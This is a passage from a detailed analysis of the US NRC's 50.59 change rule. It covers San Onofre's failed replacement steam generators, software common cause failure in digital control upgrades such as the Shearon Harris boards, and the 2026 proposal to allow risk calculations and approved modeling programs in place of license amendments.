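Dapas and colleagues replied that in nuclear purchasing the phrase means an identical item. The San Onofre replacements were not identical, and Edison had not treated them as identical, since an identical part would have counted as maintenance and needed no screening. Dapas and colleagues also saw nothing wrong with designing a change so that it would not need approval, which NEI's guide expressly lists as an option. They argued that a change that meets none of the criteria leaves the public adequately protected.

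The reply on terminology is sound, but the argument about safety is weaker, because a change that meets none of the criteria can still be unsafe. The argument also depends on the licensee having applied the criteria correctly, and the two branch chiefs doubted that Edison had. A company that designs a change to stay below the threshold has another reason to resolve doubtful points in its own favor.

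Edison's main defense was that its critics were judging with hindsight. The company cautioned in its *Root Cause Evaluation* (2012) that its findings about errors did not show whether earlier decisions had been reasonable. It also cited the NRC's 50.59 review in its defense, in a statement on the augmented team's report reposted in Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*. An NRC branch chief who oversaw San Onofre told the Inspector General's investigators that everything indicated Edison had not known of the error in the code.

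Other evidence suggests that Edison had more warning than this defense implies. KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego, reported in 2016 that letters, emails and meeting minutes showed that Edison knew of potential design problems, and that the company left them out of its 2006 briefing to the NRC. The NRC never faulted Edison for the omission. Edison's staff had repeatedly doubted the code, and although that isn't the same as knowing it was wrong, it was reason enough to have someone check the code's results independently before installation.

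### The 17 actions

In March 2015 Dapas and colleagues concluded that 50.59 was still adequate, even for major components. They listed 17 actions in eight areas, but the actions on 50.59 were limited to training and clearer guidance. The staff did not propose more inspection hours because they had found no need for them in a recent review of the inspection program, and extra hours would have required more money or less inspection elsewhere.

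Other actions addressed the cause of the leak more directly. The NRC's (2015) blog summary of the review included the topic of better identifying design issues before they lead to problems. The staff planned to write guidance for comparing new steam generators with designs that had already worked. If a design went well beyond that experience, specialists would examine it in detail, possibly including the calculations behind it. Inspectors could use the guidance even when a licensee did not need an amendment. The staff also planned to revise inspection procedures to flag major modifications that might need expert review before operation.

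### Two separate errors

Edison may have been wrong to decide that it needed no license amendment, and Mitsubishi's calculation of the flow was certainly wrong. Either error could have occurred without the other. If the NRC had never approved ABAQUS for this use, Edison needed an amendment no matter how well the steam generators later ran. The tubes would still have vibrated even if Edison had screened every change correctly.

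The two errors are connected because a 50.59 review relies on the results of design verification, which the licensee is supposed to finish before the review begins. FIT-III's figures would have made the new steam generators seem no more likely to fail than the old ones, when in fact they would have met the criterion for an increased likelihood of malfunction. A former deputy head of the regional office told the Inspector General that Edison had violated this criterion. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and others thought Edison deserved leniency because of what it had known at the time. The region never settled the matter, partly because the Friends of the Earth petition and an investigation into possible willful misconduct were still open.

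The criterion on methods of evaluation did not cover FIT-III, whose flow calculation contributed to the leak, because the San Onofre FSAR did not say how the original designers had calculated the flow. A member of the augmented team concluded that Edison therefore could not have departed from their method. The NRC spent years disputing a stress program that played no known part in the leak.

### Would an amendment review have found the flaw?

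The former head of the regional office told the Inspector General that the steam generators were "basically unlicensable" and that a reviewer would have questioned the void fraction, the share of the flow's volume that is steam. Steam moves faster than water and does less to damp a vibrating tube. The design allowed a void fraction of 95 percent, and he said that no other plant exceeded 90. His former deputy agreed that the NRC would not have approved the design.

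The investigation itself provides better evidence. One member of the augmented team, from the NRC's research office, modeled the flow independently and found inconsistencies with Edison's model. The agency was therefore able to discover that something was wrong, at least once it had a reason to look.

The acting head of the licensing office did not believe a review would have caught the problem. The region's new deputy head also doubted it. He explained that when a licensee describes its model and reports the result, NRC reviewers may accept the result without looking for errors in the model or its inputs. The former deputy thought the design was unacceptable, but he acknowledged that no requirement set a value for the void fraction, so a reviewer could not have rejected the design solely for a void fraction of 95 percent.

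The NRC's review guidance would have given a reviewer little help. The agency had clarified in 2007 that its staff should consider the vibration of steam generator tubes, but according to Dapas and colleagues, the guidance was vague about how thoroughly they should do so. Even in 2015, design tools did not fully address vibration in the plane of the U-bends. A reviewer with the correct flow figures might still have accepted the industry's assumption that the bars would prevent this vibration.

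The record of other plants cannot settle whether NRC review prevents failures like San Onofre's. If about one plant in 53 had such a failure after a replacement under 50.59, we would expect only about 0.1 failures among the six plants that obtained amendments, even with no benefit from NRC review. A clean record at those six would therefore be almost no evidence that the reviews worked.

The answer also depends on what Edison would have asked the NRC to approve. If Edison had applied only because of ABAQUS, reviewers would have concentrated on the stress calculations and might never have examined the flow. A review of the whole design would have had a better chance of finding the error in FIT-III, because the void fraction was unusual enough to raise questions even before the leak. An ordinary amendment review would probably have missed the error, but one in which specialists ran their own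 flow model might well have found it.

The former regional head suggested requiring a license amendment for any major component of the reactor coolant system, though he accepted that this would not fully validate a design. Dapas and colleagues left the rule unchanged, noting that its threshold does not depend on a modification's size or complexity.

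## Replacing analog controls with software, 2002 to 2021

Mitsubishi's miscalculation affected all four of San Onofre's new steam generators because they shared a design. Digital controls create a similar risk of common cause failure, since one programming error can stop every device that runs the same program. Engineers have no accepted way to calculate how often such an error will cause a failure, yet several criteria in 50.59 depend on that likelihood.

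US plants started out with analog controls, such as relays, dials and hard-wired circuits, many of which have become obsolete. According to the *Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (2002) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, upgrades to a plant's instruments and controls typically involve replacing analog devices with digital ones or updating existing digital ones. A digital controller can check itself continuously and alert the operators to a fault, while a fault in an analog relay may stay hidden until the next test.

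### One error in every copy

Redundancy works best when the duplicate parts fail independently. As an invented example, suppose that each of two emergency pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. The licensee then installs the same program in both pumps, and an error in it keeps both from starting once in 10,000 attempts. Each pump is only slightly less reliable than before, but the pair now fails about 100 times as often.

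Mechanical equipment can also suffer common cause failures, such as when a technician miscalibrates every instrument, but engineers can estimate failure rates from decades of records on worn valves and motors. Software does not wear out, but an error can go unnoticed for years until an unusual combination of inputs triggers it. Redundant controllers that monitor the same plant may well receive that combination at the same time. In its 2019 draft of a new Regulatory Guide 1.187, the NRC acknowledged that it had not reviewed or endorsed any industry consensus method for determining the likelihood of a software common cause failure.

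Replacing analog controls with software affects four of the eight criteria. If the software controls equipment whose failure can start an accident, that accident may become more frequent. A shared program may also make a malfunction more likely, because it weakens redundancy. Software can send wrong commands as well as stop working, so an error might open several valves together that could previously open only one at a time. That could be a new type of accident. If the FSAR covers the failure of only one pump, the failure of both may be a malfunction with a different result.

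### The guidance of 2002

The industry wrote its first guideline on digital upgrades in 1993, and the NRC endorsed it in 1995. After the NRC rewrote 50.59, EPRI and NEI revised the guideline to match, and NEI submitted it to the agency in March 2002 as NEI 01-01. The NRC endorsed the new version that November in a notice to licensees, Regulatory Issue Summary (RIS) 2002-22.

Without a failure rate for software, NEI 01-01 had engineers judge whether the likelihood of a software failure was "sufficiently low". This meant much lower than that of failures considered in the FSAR, such as the breakdown of a single pump, and about the same as that of common cause failures the FSAR leaves out, such as design flaws and maintenance errors. If it was, the licensee did not have to consider the software failure further in its 50.59 evaluation.

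NEI 01-01 required more for the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down, and for the system that starts the emergency equipment. For these systems, the licensee also had to assume that the software failed and show that other equipment or the operators could cope with the failure.

### The circuit boards at Shearon Harris

Carolina Power and Light, the licensee of the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, replaced obsolete circuit boards that compared signals from several instruments and triggered a shutdown or started emergency equipment when enough of the signals agreed. The old boards had fixed circuits, while the new ones, made by Westinghouse, had programmable chips. A data file loaded into each chip determined its logic.

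The company screened the change out, so it did not write a 50.59 evaluation. According to the NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1* (2013), the company had failed to recognize that the boards used software. The oversight is understandable, because this kind of chip does not execute a program step by step as a computer does. But an error in a data file would be present in both redundant trains.

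When inspectors questioned the screening in 2013, the company wrote an evaluation and again concluded that it did not need an amendment. It relied on an NRC document that lets reviewers disregard common cause failure if equipment is sufficiently testable, and cited Westinghouse's tests of the boards. The inspectors replied that the document was for NRC staff reviewing an application and did not help a licensee decide whether to apply.

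The inspectors also found that Westinghouse had not considered software in its failure analysis, and that commercial subcontractors had designed and programmed the boards to a lower standard than NEI 01-01 called for. The company had not analyzed whether the plant could cope if an error disabled both trains. Westinghouse had warned in a manual that software might fail when technicians connected to one type of board, and the inspectors found no sign that the company had evaluated the warning.

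On August 12, 2013, the NRC recorded a Severity Level IV violation of very low safety significance because the change had created the possibility of a malfunction with a different result. The inspectors objected that the company had no adequate basis for ruling out a software error, though they had not found one. The company concluded from the boards' tests that the protection system could still perform its function, and began preparing an application for an amendment.

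The following month, the NRC (2013) wrote to the association of pressurized-water reactor owners that about 10 other plants might have bought the same boards and also appeared not to have evaluated them adequately. The NRC added that Westinghouse had supplied the screening analysis that Harris used. If the other plants relied on it too, one supplier's mistake could have led them all to the same wrong decision, and a second engineer at each site might not have caught it.

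The NRC considered citing each plant separately, but offered to consider leniency for those that reported the problem themselves. It suggested that the owners submit a single technical report on the boards so that its staff could do one review for all of them. In April 2014 the NRC audited the boards' design and programming records as part of its review of such a report.

### The qualitative assessment

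Harris was one of several cases in which inspectors found that licensees had applied NEI 01-01 inconsistently or recorded their reasoning poorly. In 2016 the Commission directed its staff to modernize the NRC's approach to digital controls. The staff published draft guidance in July 2017, rewrote much of it, and issued it on May 31, 2018, as a supplement to RIS 2002-22. The supplement explained how a licensee could use a "qualitative assessment" of the equipment's design, the quality of its development and its operating experience to show that a software failure was sufficiently unlikely (NRC 2018).

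One useful design feature is a watchdog timer, a separate device that detects when a program has stopped responding. Another is any arrangement that prevents a single event from triggering an error in redundant controllers at the same time. It also helps if the device is simple enough to test thoroughly. The licensee judges the quality of development by examining which standards the supplier followed, how it tested the program and how it controlled changes to it. Operating experience counts only if the earlier equipment had a similar design and worked in similar conditions, so it is harder to use for custom software than for a widely sold product.

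A strength in one area can compensate for a weakness in another, so thorough testing of a simple device may make up for a short operating record. The licensee must write down its reasoning in enough detail for an independent reader to check it. If it then concludes that the likelihood of failure is sufficiently low, it can leave the effects of the software failure out of its 50.59 evaluation, and the failure does not trigger any of the four criteria that depend on likelihood. For the criteria on new accidents and new results, the NRC reasoned that the rule covers only events about as likely as those already in the FSAR.

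The NRC listed changes that licensees could probably make this way without approval, including digital relays, recorders and circuit breakers, along with controls for chillers and for the voltage of emergency diesel generators. The NRC expected these changes to be straightforward if the new devices did not connect previously separate systems or reduce redundancy. A licensee has to examine a modification more closely if it puts several functions into one controller or links redundant equipment through a network, because a single fault could spread further than before.

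The supplement was not meant for replacing the reactor protection system or the system that starts the emergency equipment, or for changing their internal logic. It therefore did not cover boards like those at Harris.

### What counts as a different result

If a licensee cannot show that a software failure is sufficiently unlikely, it has to compare the failure's result with the results in its FSAR. NEI and the NRC staff disagreed about which results to compare.

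NEI 96-07, the industry's main guide, told engineers to check whether the FSAR had evaluated a malfunction at the level of a component or of a whole system. If the FSAR assumed that one pump failed while the other kept running, the failure of both was a different result. In January 2019 NEI asked the NRC to endorse a new Appendix D to the guide, on digital modifications. Under Appendix D, engineers would compare results only with the FSAR's safety analyses, so the failure of both pumps would count as a different result only if it affected the outcome of one of those analyses.

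The 1999 change of wording to "a different result" gave NEI some support because it directed attention to a malfunction's effects, and the most important effects are those on the reactor and the public. In its comments on the NRC's draft endorsement, NEI also pointed out that its procedure began by identifying every function directly or indirectly related to the change. An engineer who followed the procedure should therefore notice if a minor device supported something in a safety analysis.

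The NRC's staff objected that the rule refers to malfunctions evaluated anywhere in the FSAR. They criticized an example in Appendix D about radiation monitors inside the plant. NEI had reasoned that because no safety analysis relied on the monitors, their failure could not produce a different result. The staff answered that other parts of the FSAR might describe what happens when a monitor fails, and that a licensee had to compare the new failure with those descriptions too.

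The staff had the better argument on this point, because NEI's approach would have made it easiest to change the equipment that the safety analyses covered least. Some licensees had done something similar before 1999 by exempting parts that were not mentioned in their FSARs.

NEI submitted a revised Appendix D on May 13, 2020, and the staff withdrew their objection. A week later they explained why to a subcommittee of the ACRS, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews safety questions for the Commission. The NRC endorsed the appendix in June 2020, in Revision 2 of Regulatory Guide 1.187. Under the revised text, a failure has a different result in either of two situations:

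- It invalidates a basic assumption behind the FSAR's evaluation of a malfunction, such as the assumption that only one of two redundant parts will fail.
- An existing safety analysis no longer covers the plant's condition, for instance because a calculated temperature would exceed the analysis's acceptance limit.

The staff thus accepted NEI's use of acceptance limits, which NEI's main guide had not mentioned for this purpose, but kept a check on lost redundancy. They also explained that one of the basic assumptions is that emergency systems will work when the safety analysis relies on them.

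The acceptance limits must come from the FSAR or documents it refers to, so a licensee cannot use a more generous limit from the NRC's regulations. But some FSARs state that a result is acceptable without specifying a limit. A plant with a vague FSAR may therefore be unable to make a comparison that another plant with the same equipment can make. The old "margin of safety" test had the same problem.

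The NRC endorsed Appendix D for digital modifications only. It also accepted NEI's more flexible treatment of the displays and controls that operators use. Under the main guide, every change to these needed a full evaluation. Now a licensee that replaces a dial with a digital display can skip that evaluation if it finds no adverse effect. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), the agency issued Revision 3 in June 2021 to address a further clarification.

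### Two chillers under each reading

Suppose a plant has two chillers, either of which can cool both emergency pumps. The FSAR's evaluation of a failed chiller assumes that the other one works. The licensee wants to replace both chillers' analog controls with identical digital controllers. After a power cut, both controllers would restart together, so an error in their restart instructions could stop both chillers.

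The licensee begins by assessing qualitatively how likely the two controllers are to fail from the same cause. The licensee might choose a simple model with no network connection, set the two controllers to restart at different times, and find that the same model has worked for years in similar conditions elsewhere. If it concludes that such a failure is sufficiently unlikely, it can install the controllers without prior approval, provided that the rest of the change meets none of the criteria for requiring approval.

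If the assessment does not support that conclusion, the answer depends on how the licensee compares results. The loss of both chillers is a different result if only the equipment is compared, because the FSAR considered the loss of only one. Under NEI's 2019 proposal, engineers would calculate how warm the pumps became. Suppose the pumps still work at 120 degrees Fahrenheit, a limit invented for this example. If they stayed below it, the outcome of the accident analysis would be unchanged and the licensee would not need an amendment. Under the 2020 text, the licensee would need an amendment however cool the pumps stayed, because the FSAR's assumption of one working chiller would no longer hold.

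The 2020 text is more permissive for equipment that the safety analyses do not rely on, such as the main feedwater pumps that supply a plant's steam generators in normal operation. New digital controls might be able to stop both pumps at once, where previously only one was likely to stop. If the FSAR already analyzes a complete loss of feedwater and the consequences are within its limits, this failure does not produce a different result.

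| Failure caused by shared software | Judged by the equipment alone | NEI's 2019 proposal | Text endorsed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chillers stop, pumps stay cool enough | Amendment | No amendment | Amendment |
| Both chillers stop, pumps overheat and fail | Amendment | Amendment | Amendment |
| Both main feedwater pumps stop | Amendment | No amendment | No amendment |

The table covers only the criterion on different results. In the feedwater case, the licensee would still have to ask whether the frequency of a complete loss of feedwater had increased more than minimally.

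### How much the assessment proves

Operating experience alone can rarely establish that a software failure is as unlikely as the guidance requires. If a device has worked in *n* independent trials without failing, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 successful starts. A plant that starts each of two chillers once a month would need 1,250 years. A thousand identical chillers that start daily in other buildings would reach 30,000 starts in a month, but nearly all of those starts would be routine and might never produce the inputs that trigger a software error.

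An anonymous commenter on the 2019 draft asked the NRC what evidence and data it used to decide when the chance of a common failure was low enough. The NRC (2020) said in a draft reply that this was decided case by case under the 2018 supplement, and it offered no data.

The assessment works better for failures that engineers can foresee. If they realize that a power cut could trigger the same error in both controllers, they can stagger the restarts. A watchdog timer can deal with many errors that freeze the program, even if nobody has identified them, but it may not detect a program that keeps running and gives the wrong command. The assessment is therefore reasonable for a simple device with few possible inputs, and the NRC was right to treat protection systems differently. The assessment becomes weaker as software gets more complicated, because engineers can test a smaller share of what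 the program might do.

A mistake in the assessment can also produce wrong answers to all four criteria, because once the licensee judges the failure sufficiently unlikely, it need not consider the consequences, however severe they would be.

The same commenter compared the guidance with the US aviation regulator's handling of the Boeing 737, citing a newspaper report that regulators had not assessed a later version of an automated system involved in two crashes. The NRC replied that the aviation process concerned new approvals, whereas 50.59 concerned changes to plants already licensed. The legal difference is real, but it does not address the commenter's worry that a company might change safety software after the regulator last examined it. The NRC also pointed to its inspections and to the exclusion of protection systems from the 2018 supplement. It confirmed that when a licensee needs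 no amendment, there is no environmental review and no opportunity for a hearing.

### Deferred upgrades and later guidance

Many licensees put off digital upgrades, especially to protection systems. After Harris, they had good reason to be cautious because installing new boards could lead to a violation, while keeping the old design required no 50.59 evaluation. It is hard to tell how much of the delay the rule caused, because digital equipment for nuclear plants is expensive to design and test even without the rule, and the NRC has no application to count when a licensee abandons an upgrade before applying for an amendment.

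Delaying replacement is also risky, because old equipment becomes harder to repair and lacks the self-checking of newer devices. A 50.59 evaluation does not cover these risks, since the rule applies only when a licensee proposes a change. For simpler equipment, the 2018 supplement reduced the incentive to delay, and licensees have used it. Mirion (2025), an equipment supplier, described a project in which an engineering contractor wrote the qualitative assessment of software failure for a utility's 50.59 evaluation.

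Guidance since then has focused on the systems that the supplement left out. In January 2021 the NRC revised its instructions to staff for reviewing whether a plant can cope with hidden design defects in digital safety systems. NEI drafted industry guidance on the most important of these systems, *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023), and updated it in July 2023 to reflect a new Commission decision. Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.187 remains the current guidance on 50.59, although the NRC has drafted a fourth revision that deals with calculated risk.

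## Calculated risk as a test for approval, 1995 to 2026

The draft fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.187 accompanies a much larger proposal, which the NRC released on July 1, 2026. One part of the proposal would let licensees use a risk calculation to show that a change increases the likelihood of accidents and malfunctions no more than minimally. Another would let them replace the methods in their safety analyses under an NRC-approved program.

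### How a plant calculates its risk

The accident analyses in an FSAR assume an accident happens and check that the plant can withstand it. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents happen and how often the plant would fail to withstand them. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate the frequency of each. They trace the sequences of events that could follow, depending on which safety equipment works. They calculate the frequency of each sequence by multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probability of the failures that follow.

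Suppose, using invented figures, that a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and that both emergency pumps fail in one of every 1,000 breaks. The reactor then loses its emergency cooling once in 10 million years. If this would damage the core, the sequence adds 1 in 10 million to the plant's core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. The PRA adds up all such sequences to get the total. The large early release frequency (LERF) counts only accidents in which a large amount of radioactivity escapes before people nearby can get away. It is normally much lower than the CDF because in most accidents the containment building holds.

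### Risk in amendment requests

In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed to using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) more widely. Three years later it published Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explained how a licensee could use PRA results to support a license amendment request. Under the guide, an increase in core damage frequency is "very small" if it is below 1 in a million per reactor-year. The threshold for large early release frequency is a tenth of that.

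To win approval, a licensee needs a low risk estimate and must also maintain safety margins and defense in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to a release. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* also refers licensees to an engineering standard for the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which covers hazards inside and outside the plant while the reactor is at power.

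While writing these thresholds, the NRC staff worried in a paper for the commissioners (NRC, 1997) that they and licensees would spend significant effort on changes in CDF and LERF too small to estimate meaningfully. The industry objected to a proposed guideline on total CDF, saying that many plants would not meet it and could therefore propose few changes.

In 1999 the NRC refused to let licensees use the thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174 under 50.59, because it had written them for changes that its own staff would review. It left open the possibility of allowing PRA once it had the necessary standards and guidance. The caution was reasonable, because NRC staff can question the PRA in an amendment request and judge whether the plant still has enough defense in depth, while a licensee using 50.59 would have made those checks without prior NRC review.

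### The proposed 50.59(e)

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The agency cites three specific instructions in the order as reasons for the July 2026 proposal. They concern design changes during construction, the risks that safety assessments should focus on, and the length of renewed licenses. None mentions 50.59, which the NRC took up as part of the general revision.

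In its proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC argues that the Atomic Energy Act requires an amendment only for significant changes and gives the Commission wide discretion to define "significant." A new paragraph, 50.59(e), would use that discretion for the first two of the eight criteria, which cover the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. A licensee could show that an increase in either was minimal by calculating its effect on CDF and LERF.

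The PRA would have to represent everything the change affects, and the NRC would need to have accepted the same model in an earlier approved application. The licensee would also have to show that the plant kept its safety margins and defense in depth. The other six criteria would still apply, so a change with almost no effect on CDF would need an amendment if, for example, it caused pressure in the containment to exceed the containment's design pressure.

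The NRC's guidance on the new paragraph is in DG-1466, the draft revision of Regulatory Guide 1.187. The numerical limits appear in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC chairman from the agency's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The table compares these limits with the older thresholds for amendment requests.

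| Per reactor-year | CDF | LERF |
|---|---|---|
| "Very small" increase in Regulatory Guide 1.174 | below 1 in 1 million | below 1 in 10 million |
| Increase allowed under 50.59(e) | below 1 in 2 million | below 1 in 20 million |
| Limit on the plant's total under 50.59(e) | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |

The new limits on a single change are half the older ones, a sensible caution for changes that the NRC would not review first.

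Using the new paragraph, 50.59(e), would be voluntary. Most licensees now rely on engineering judgment, and the NRC says the paragraph would not alter that practice. An engineer with a doubtful change could try both tests and use whichever one the change passes. The NRC could prevent this by requiring licensees to record any calculation that came out above the limits.

### One increase and twenty-five

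Suppose a plant's CDF is 2.00 per 100,000 reactor-years, and a modification would raise it to 2.04. The increase of 1 in 2.5 million is below the limit of 1 in 2 million. If the LERF also stays within its limits and the licensee can justify the remaining margins and defense in depth, the change passes the first two criteria. A modification that raised the CDF to 2.05 would fail the calculated test, because the increase would equal the limit and the rule requires it to be lower.

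Twenty-five modifications like the first would each pass, and together they would raise the CDF to 3.00 per 100,000, 50% above its starting value. The limit on the total would stop the licensee only at the 200th modification, when the CDF would reach 10 per 100,000. The permitted increase in CDF stays the same size until the plant reaches that limit, whereas the permitted increase in dose shrinks as the dose approaches its own limit.

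However, a PRA gives a total for the plant's risk, which engineering judgment does not. If a licensee had calculated the effect of every change since 2027, an inspector in 2047 could see how far the plant's risk had risen. The licensee would have to run the old and new plant configurations through the same model, because licensees revise their PRAs as they collect data, and a revision that lowered the calculated CDF could hide an increase caused by changes to the plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised concerns about updates to a PRA after the NRC had accepted it, and about the model's quality and uncertainties, but thought that decades of peer reviews of plants' PRAs had shown these concerns were manageable.

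A test based on calculated risk can also permit a much larger loss of reliability in a single system than the current guidance does. In the pipe-break example, the two pumps contribute 1 in 10 million to the plant's CDF. A change could add almost 5 in 10 million before it reached the limit, so the pumps could become nearly six times as likely to fail together. Where a licensee calculates the likelihood of a malfunction, NEI's guide allows it to increase by a factor of two. The NRC might well object that a sixfold increase weakens defense in depth, but under 50.59 the licensee would be the first to judge whether it does.

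A change in total CDF is also a net figure. If a modification makes pipe breaks more dangerous and power cuts less dangerous, the two effects partly cancel. Offsetting them is sensible if the aim is to limit the plant's overall risk, but under the 1999 approach a licensee cannot use an improvement under one criterion to excuse a loss under another.

### Approving a program for methods

The second proposed change concerns the eighth criterion, which restricts changes to methods of evaluation. The NRC now argues that this restriction discourages better analysis. Computers have become far more powerful since most FSARs were written, so a modern simulation may predict an accident more accurately than the original method. If it also predicts a lower temperature or pressure, the licensee generally has to apply for an amendment to use it, and the licensee and the NRC both spend time on a change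 that may improve the safety analysis. The staff foresaw in 1997 that methods would improve, but insisted that a new method be valid and that licensees use the same method to compare the plant before and after a change.

Under a new section, 50.221, a licensee could set up a program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that software solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the software's predictions with measurements, such as those from a test rig. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the predictions could be from the truth. The licensee could adopt a new method without an amendment if the NRC had approved the program for that method and the method then met the program's standards.

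The NRC would thus examine how a licensee decides that a model is credible, rather than each new model. It cites 2023 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration and a standard under development in aviation as examples of the same approach. But the NRC rejected a single program for all models because reactors and the physics of their accidents differ too much, so a licensee would need an approved process tailored to each method of evaluation. The licensee could then revise or replace that method repeatedly under the same process.

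Under DG-1468, the draft guide for these programs, the licensee rates each model by how much a decision depends on it and how serious an error would be. Models with higher ratings need more evidence. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the approach is meant for models of low or medium risk, which implies that the NRC would still review high-risk models. The committee also asked the NRC to define "modeling and simulation" and suggested that the term include PRAs and structural analyses as well as traditional safety calculations. If the programs cover PRAs, a licensee could in principle use them to revise the PRA on which the other new flexibility depends.

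The NRC and its advisers disagree about who would benefit. The agency expects the programs to be especially useful for new types of reactor, which begin with few data and could improve their models as they operate. The committee thought the programs would attract established suppliers, but that developers of new reactors might struggle to use them because they lack the experience and test results needed for validation. The committee's argument is stronger for a reactor that has not yet run. The NRC's becomes more plausible after some years of operation, although normal operation produces few measurements of accident conditions.

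### Change rules for new reactors

Some developers will license their plants under Part 53, a separate set of rules for new reactors that took effect in April 2026. Its provision on changes, section 53.1550, restricts new methods in much the same way as 50.59, but also exempts methods that a licensee may use under an NRC-approved industry code. The July proposal would give Part 53 licensees the same option of an approved program.

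For another group of new plants, the NRC has already accepted a risk-based alternative to 50.59. On June 11, 2026, the NRC (2026) announced Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses, with some clarifications, NEI 22-05, a method for evaluating changes that NEI issued in January 2024. The method is for plants whose designers followed two other NEI guides and so drew much of their safety case from a PRA. The criteria in 50.59 may not suit these plants, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the notice, *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026). The method is voluntary, and a licensee that uses it must request exemptions from the existing rules and propose suitable license conditions.

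The limits in DG-1466 would be a poor fit for many new designs. If a reactor had a CDF of 1 in 10 million, an increase of just under 1 in 2 million would make core damage almost six times as frequent and still pass. Some designs use molten fuel, for which "core damage" has no clear meaning. NRC staff have said they will consider other measures for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Guidance on what makes a PRA acceptable for these reactors is still provisional. The agency first issued it for a two-year trial in March 2022 and has now reissued it for trial use with few changes, according to the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*.

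### What a PRA can leave out

The increase in the worked example was 2 percent of the plant's CDF, while the uncertainty in a PRA's total is usually far larger. The calculation is still useful because most of the uncertain figures, such as the frequency of earthquakes, are the same before and after a change, so errors in them largely cancel when the licensee subtracts one result from the other. If new equipment can fail in a way that the old equipment could not, errors in estimating that failure do not cancel, because it is counted only in the result after the change.

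Software is hard to cover in a PRA because there is no accepted failure rate for shared programming errors. A PRA may leave these errors out or use a figure that is little more than a guess. The proposal requires the PRA to cover the change fully, which should keep a licensee from using a model that omits the new software. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), its slides for a public meeting on August 5, the NRC asked the public whether the change to 50.59 would work for plants with digital systems, so it evidently has doubts.

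The same requirement would limit the use of 50.59(e) for changes made while the reactor is shut down. A PRA that covered only core damage with the reactor at power would show no increase in risk from Millstone's early unloading of fuel, however hot the storage pool became. A less careful licensee might report the increase as zero without recognizing that the PRA did not cover the change.

The test of defense in depth and safety margins is supposed to catch risks that the PRA misses. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that the proposed guidance gave plenty of detail on the PRA but very little on this test. DG-1466 calls for "documentation and justification" of how a plant keeps its defense in depth and its margins, but gives no criteria for judging whether it has. NRC staff check these judgments in amendment requests, whereas under 50.59(e) the licensee would approve its own.

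The committee recommended that early audits or inspections focus on these judgments and that the staff adjust the guidance based on the findings. This is sensible, but it works only if inspectors read the evaluations, and the engineering inspection that began in July 2026 does not require them to read any. The NRC would have to add such reviews to its inspection plans.

### San Onofre under the proposed rule

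The calculated test would probably not have stopped San Onofre's new steam generators. A broken tube can release radioactivity past the containment building, so tube breaks matter especially for the LERF. Suppose a PRA used a frequency of one tube break in 1,000 reactor-years, and one break in 10,000 led to a large early release. (These figures are also invented.) Doubling the frequency of breaks would add 1 in 10 million to the LERF, twice the proposed limit. The test is strict enough to catch a modest rise in tube failures if the analysts know about it.

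Edison's analysts would not have known this, because of the error in Mitsubishi's flow code. For a PRA, they would have taken the failure rate from earlier steam generators, perhaps lowering it for the better alloy, and found little or no added risk. Edison would not have got as far as this calculation, because it had screened out the changes to the tubes and supports.

The proposal on methods would have had mixed effects. With an approved program covering stress analysis, Edison could have adopted ABAQUS after validating it. The long dispute over whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for the same use would have been unnecessary, and inspectors could have asked the simpler question of whether Edison had followed its program.

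The serious error in FIT-III might still have gone undetected. The licensee chooses which models its program covers, and Edison would have had little reason to include a supplier's flow code that did not replace any method described in the FSAR. If Edison had included FIT-III, it would have had to compare the code's predictions with measurements, which would have given it a better chance of finding the error than any 50.59 evaluation did. The proposal would be considerably stronger on this point if the NRC required licensees to include the codes used to design major components.

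### The rest of the package

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the proposal as a set of options for licensees. In Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, he said that the agency did not want to force new technologies into frameworks that no longer suited them, and criticized exemptions as inefficient and unpredictable. The whole package combines 17 measures in more than 550 pages. The agency estimates that it would save the NRC and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

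The package's size creates difficulties because some of its other measures would change limits that 50.59 relies on. One would raise the design limit for radiation doses in the control room from 5 rem to 10, and up to 25 for plants that can justify it by their risk. In the NRC's control-room example from 1999, a modification that raised the dose from 4 to 4.5 rem needed an amendment. With a limit of 10 rem, the allowed increase would be 0.6 rem, so the same modification would pass the dose test even though the wording of the dose criteria had not changed. At 25 rem, the allowed increase would be 2.1 rem.

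The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal in general terms but warned that the breadth and speed of the work could produce contradictions and gaps. It urged the staff to look for them during the comment period.

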